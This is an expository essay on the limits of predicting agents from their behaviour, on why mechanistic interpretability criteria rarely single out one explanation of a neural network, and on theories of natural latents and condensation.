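Often an observer has watched an agent in only one environment and wants to know what it would do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much the observer can infer. They assume that the agent maximises its expected utility according to some causal model, that the observer can see the results of its decisions, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the observed environment.

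In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Under either treatment, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Hospitals then want to use the AI for people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The observer needs to know which treatment the AI would choose for these patients.

For patients whose blood pressure was already good, the drug changes nothing, so the existing results still apply. The AI could believe anything about the other 60 per cent, because nobody has seen how they respond with good blood pressure. At one extreme, the AI expects a treatment to fail for all of them, and at the other, it expects the treatment to work for all of them:

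| | Good blood pressure and good outcome, before the drug | Patients the drug affects | Success rate the AI might expect with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 60% | 20% to 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 60% | 40% to 100% |

The AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 40 − 80 = −40 percentage points or as high as 100 − 20 = 80. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that produce identical behaviour and results before the drug. With the drug, the first model implies success rates of 20 per cent for treatment 0 and 80 per cent for treatment 1, so an AI with this model would choose treatment 1. The second implies 80 per cent for treatment 0 and 40 per cent for treatment 1, so an AI with that model would choose treatment 0.

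Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. When the outcome is simply good or bad and the agent observes nothing before it decides, the observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, good) > P_d*(z, good) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here z is the condition the intervention will impose (good blood pressure in the example), and each P is a probability observed before the intervention. The left-hand side is the worst result the agent could expect from d, and the right-hand side is the best it could expect from d*. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.4 for treatment 1 and the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0.

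Prediction is easier when the new circumstances resemble the old ones. Suppose 90 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure. Suppose also that 60 per cent of all patients had both good blood pressure and a good outcome under treatment 1, compared with 45 per cent under treatment 0. With the drug, the AI must then expect treatment 1 to succeed for 60 to 70 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 45 to 55 per cent, so it will choose treatment 1 whatever its model is.

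Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone cannot establish how harmful or fair an AI believes its own decisions to be. An observer would therefore need other evidence to tell whether the AI expected a treatment to harm some patients.

### What the known goal contributes

These results rely on the agent's goals being known and the agent being competent, instead of on a simplicity prior. The observer looks for a causal model in which the doctor's choices are the best way for her to get what she wants, rather than the shortest model that fits those choices. An observer who is wrong about what she wants can therefore also misjudge what she believes.

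Suppose the doctor also dislikes treatment A's side effects, and would give up as much as 10 percentage points in the chance of a cure to avoid them. When the hidden cause is 1 and the experimenter controls B, she switches at β = 0.8 instead of 0.9. An observer who thinks she cares only about cures will underestimate how effective she believes A to be. One more experiment would expose this error. If the experimenter makes both treatments work half the time, a doctor who cared only about cures would be indifferent, but this doctor chooses B.

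These experiments can therefore partly test an assumed goal, provided that the doctor understands them and chooses what she prefers. Without those assumptions, we face another form of the problem of separating goals from planning. A doctor might want her patients to stay ill but interpret every result backwards, thinking that a treatment fails whenever the experimenter makes it work. She would make the same choice as the well-meaning doctor in every one of these experiments. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world.

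Halpern and Piermont's framework excludes the confused doctor because it assumes that an agent that chooses to set a variable to some value expects the variable to take that value. The other results require the observer to know already that the agent is competent. The observer could check this by changing the environment and trying each decision, but those experiments would reveal much of the environment's causal structure without the agent. If the agent does make mistakes, Ceriscioli suggests studying its causal beliefs instead. The observer would then have to decide whether a doctor who switches at 0.8 has a false belief about treatment A, dislikes its side effects or has simply chosen badly.

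## Whether full access to the mechanism settles its structure, 2024–2026

An observer who could look inside the doctor's head would not have to infer everything from her prescriptions. Nobody can do this with a person, but anyone with a copy of a trained neural network can do it with the network. A neural network is a long calculation in which many small units, called neurons, combine numbers from the previous layer and pass on the result. The observer can read every number, change any of them and rerun the calculation, so no arrow in the network's causal graph is hidden.

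That graph is usually far too large to explain anything, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a simpler algorithm that the network carries out, and for the parts that carry out each step. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria leave a single explanation and found that they almost never do, although researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task as if there were only one.

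### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation must state which logic gates turn the inputs into the output and where each gate is in the network.

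Researchers can look for such an explanation in two ways. One is to find the location first. They look for a circuit, which is a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and test whether it still gives the right answers when the rest of the network is deleted. They then interpret each neuron by dividing its values into 0s and 1s, so that some logic gate gives its 0 or 1 from those of the neurons that feed it.

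The other way is to propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Researchers test for it with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input and record the values of the neurons that supposedly hold some variable of the algorithm. They then run it on a second input with those neurons set to the recorded values. The output should match what the algorithm would give after the same exchange. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges in which the two outputs match, and Méloux and colleagues required 100 per cent.

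The search that started with the location found 85 circuits that passed, with an average of 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. The search that started with the algorithm covered only two candidates, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they disagree about the algorithm or its location.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The figures for the first method are undercounts because the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent did by the second.

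It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Large models also use the same neurons for many tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations. But in a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

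### Where the extra explanations come from

Some circuits pass because the network contains redundant parts. For example, a six-tick box might have two identical counters, either of which can close the switch. Each counter is a valid circuit because the box fires correctly without the other. Someone who finds only one counter and calls it "the" mechanism will wrongly expect the box to stop firing when they remove it.

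Other explanations differ only in how they simplify the same facts. For one circuit in another "exclusive or" network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. The boundaries they report for one of its neurons imply that its value falls into three ranges. A logic gate has only two outputs, so the researcher has to choose where to divide them:

| Inputs | Neuron's value | Reading if the boundary is −0.003 | Reading if the boundary is 0.321 |
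|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | Between the two | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The first boundary makes the neuron a "not both" gate, and the second makes it a "neither" gate. The observer already knows everything about this neuron, and each reading leaves out part of that knowledge.

A third group of explanations differ in a way that an experiment could test. Two of the 24 interpretations are identical except for the last step, where two neurons, u and v, feed the output. In one interpretation, the output is "not u" and v has no effect. In the other, it is "v and not u". The two give the same output on every ordinary input because none makes u and v both 0. If someone forced both neurons to 0, the output would be 1 under the first interpretation and 0 under the second. The first method doesn't include this experiment. Interchange interventions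 do test unusual combinations of values, but they still left 159 explanations of the main example.

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether a completely different explanation should be rejected merely because it needs one more node. In the examples above, counting parts doesn't help much. The two spare counters are equally large, and all 24 interpretations use the same neurons and connections. Counting logic gates would favour "not u" over "v and not u", but the shorter formula could be wrong, because whether v affects the output is a fact about the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every part an explanation leaves out.

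### When the translation does the work

The second method depends on a translation between the network's numbers and the algorithm's variables. Researchers call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network if, under this translation, it responds to interventions as the network does. The six-tick box shows what can go wrong when any translation is allowed.

Suppose the box contains a single wheel with six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and someone wants to show that it contains independent counters of two and three. They relabel the positions as pairs, so that position 1 becomes "1, 1" and position 4 becomes "0, 1". To set the counter of two to zero when the wheel is at position 1, they look up "0, 1" and move the wheel to position 4. One tick later the wheel is at position 5, or "1, 2", which is where independent counters would be, and every other intervention also gives the result that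 independent counters would.

The same wheel also passes the test as a counter of two that carries into a counter of three. In that labelling, position 1 is "1, 0", so setting the counter of two to zero means moving the wheel from position 1 to position 0. All three wirings of the two counters pass the test, although the box contains none of them.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that neural networks have the same problem under five assumptions:

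- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different values in it.
- In every layer, some setting of the neurons produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Any algorithm for the same task is then a causal abstraction of the network, if the translation can be any reversible function and the interventions use only values that inputs can produce. The second and third assumptions suggest how this is possible. Since a layer's values identify the input, the translation can itself compute the algorithm's variables from them. After an intervention, it can map the changed variables to a setting of the neurons that produces the same output as the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues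 describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that a computer can learn such translations in practice. In one task, a model completes a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and answers accordingly. They looked for this algorithm in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A flexible translation achieved 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

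It helps to restrict the translation to a linear one, which can only rotate or reflect the space of a layer's values. Linear translations came close to a perfect score only once the largest model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as evidence that the model stores the information linearly, but admit they cannot justify this view formally. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

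To use a simplicity prior over translations, researchers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler translation, and nobody knows a principled way to decide this. A theory of how networks store information could supply the missing assumption. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives conditions under which a language model's internal values are a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts behind a text. One condition is that the text almost completely determines the concepts. Where the conditions hold, researchers would have a reason to prefer linear translations, though they would still have to separate the mixture into individual concepts.

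### Whether several explanations do any harm

One reply is that nobody needs a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Their example is a dispute over one method of finding variables in networks. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered in part that the resulting explanations still supported prediction and manipulation. Physicists also use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

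This reply works for the wheel, because all three labellings correctly predict what happens when someone turns it. It doesn't work for "not u" and "v and not u", which make different predictions about the same experiment.

Some of the translations in Sutter's experiments also fail the pragmatic standard. A translation trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. An explanation that fails on new names is not much use for prediction. Sutter and colleagues therefore think that tests on new cases should be central to this kind of analysis.

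### Hidden variables that two models must share

Results are more positive for the variables in an agent's model of the world. Levine asks whether two models that make the same predictions must have variables that translate into each other, or whether an alien mind could use concepts that people cannot express. He presents two theories as first answers.

Suppose a gardener keeps a page of notes for each of two beds. Each page records whether there was frost last night, which is the same for both beds, and whether slugs visited that bed, which is independent of everything else. Alice explains the similarity between the pages by frost, and Bob explains it by the night's lowest temperature. Anyone who knows the temperature can work out whether there was frost, but can't work out the temperature from the frost, because many temperatures are below freezing.

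Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when Alice can be certain of this without knowing what Bob's variable is. They assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's hidden variable, or *latent*, explains the whole connection between them. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
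- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Frost meets both conditions, but the lowest temperature meets only the first because the pages don't record it. The theorem is that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

If each page determines Λ, then Λ is information that the pages share. Everything they share has to pass through Bob's latent, so his latent must determine Λ. For the converse, Bob could use either whole page as his latent, since each trivially explains any connection between itself and the other. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each page on its own must determine her latent.

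If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in the names of their values. Moore proved the same kind of uniqueness for the states of the smallest machine. Here simplicity follows from the two conditions and doesn't have to be assumed, because every latent that satisfies mediation determines the natural one and therefore contains at least as much information.

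The theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The second batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

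A natural latent doesn't always exist. If each batch had only one flip, neither flip would reveal much about the coin, and no latent would meet both conditions. Even when one exists, the theorem guarantees only that some function translates Bob's latent into Alice's, and that function could be as complicated as the translations in Sutter's theorem. The theorem also doesn't give the direction of any arrow, because mediation concerns only independence.

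### Descriptions that come apart in the same places

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with many latents at once, each of which helps to describe a different group of observations. Add a third bed to the garden, and suppose that frost and each visit by slugs are as likely as not. The three pages then contain four bits of information, one for frost and three for slugs. The gardener could store them in several ways:

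| What the gardener stores | Bits needed for all three pages | Bits needed for the first page | Bits needed for the second page |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file containing everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The first page, consulted for every bed, and slug records for the other two | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A frost record, consulted for every bed, and a slug record for each | 4 | 2 | 2 |

All three ways take four bits in total, so a preference for the shortest description doesn't decide between them. Eisenstat also counts how much of the description is needed to reconstruct each group of observations. This amount can never be less than the information in that group. A perfect condensation reaches the minimum for every group at once, and only the third way does so. *Condensation and relevance* draws an analogy with physical compression, which squeezes everything together, and physical condensation, which also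 sorts it into separate drops, so that answering a typical question takes only a few of them.

Eisenstat proved that, for any two perfect condensations of the same observations and any group of those observations, the latents that cover at least that group in one condensation together determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa. Every perfect condensation of the gardener's notes therefore contains a record equivalent to frost.

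A perfect condensation need not contain a record of slugs. Another gardener could store the frost record and, for each bed, whether exactly one of frost and slugs occurred. This second record takes one bit per bed, the same as a slug record, and combining it with the frost record reveals whether there were slugs. This condensation is just as perfect, but someone who read it as a causal graph might conclude that frost affects slugs. *Elementary condensation* summarises the theory, roughly, as the claim that data have a right set of concepts on which any two good enough descriptions will agree. In the slug example, the two descriptions agree only on what their records contain when combined.

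Perfect condensation is also rare, because each observation must by itself reveal all the latents it shares with others. A 2026 post, *Research directions in condensation*, proposes a weaker version in which several observations together reveal a latent. In its main example, the latents are the biases of a set of dice, and each observation could be the sum of rolls of two different dice. Many sums together reveal the biases, although a single sum gives little information about either die.

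If no two latents affect nearly the same observations, the latents of two such condensations should match one to one. Otherwise, it may take a few latents in one to determine a single latent in the other. This happens with a random walk, a path in which each step is up or down by chance. Two people can each describe the path by recording its height at a different set of places, and neither set is the right one. The post states these results informally, without proofs, and includes a request for less artificial examples.

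Neither theory supplies labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences". Wentworth and Lorell leave the agents to work out which words refer to which latents. Condensation adds some information by pairing each latent with the group of observations it helps to describe. For the tenant, it might separate a latent that affects only her evenings from one that also affects her mornings. Two observers could agree on the evening latent and still disagree about whether it is tiredness or a taste for warmth.
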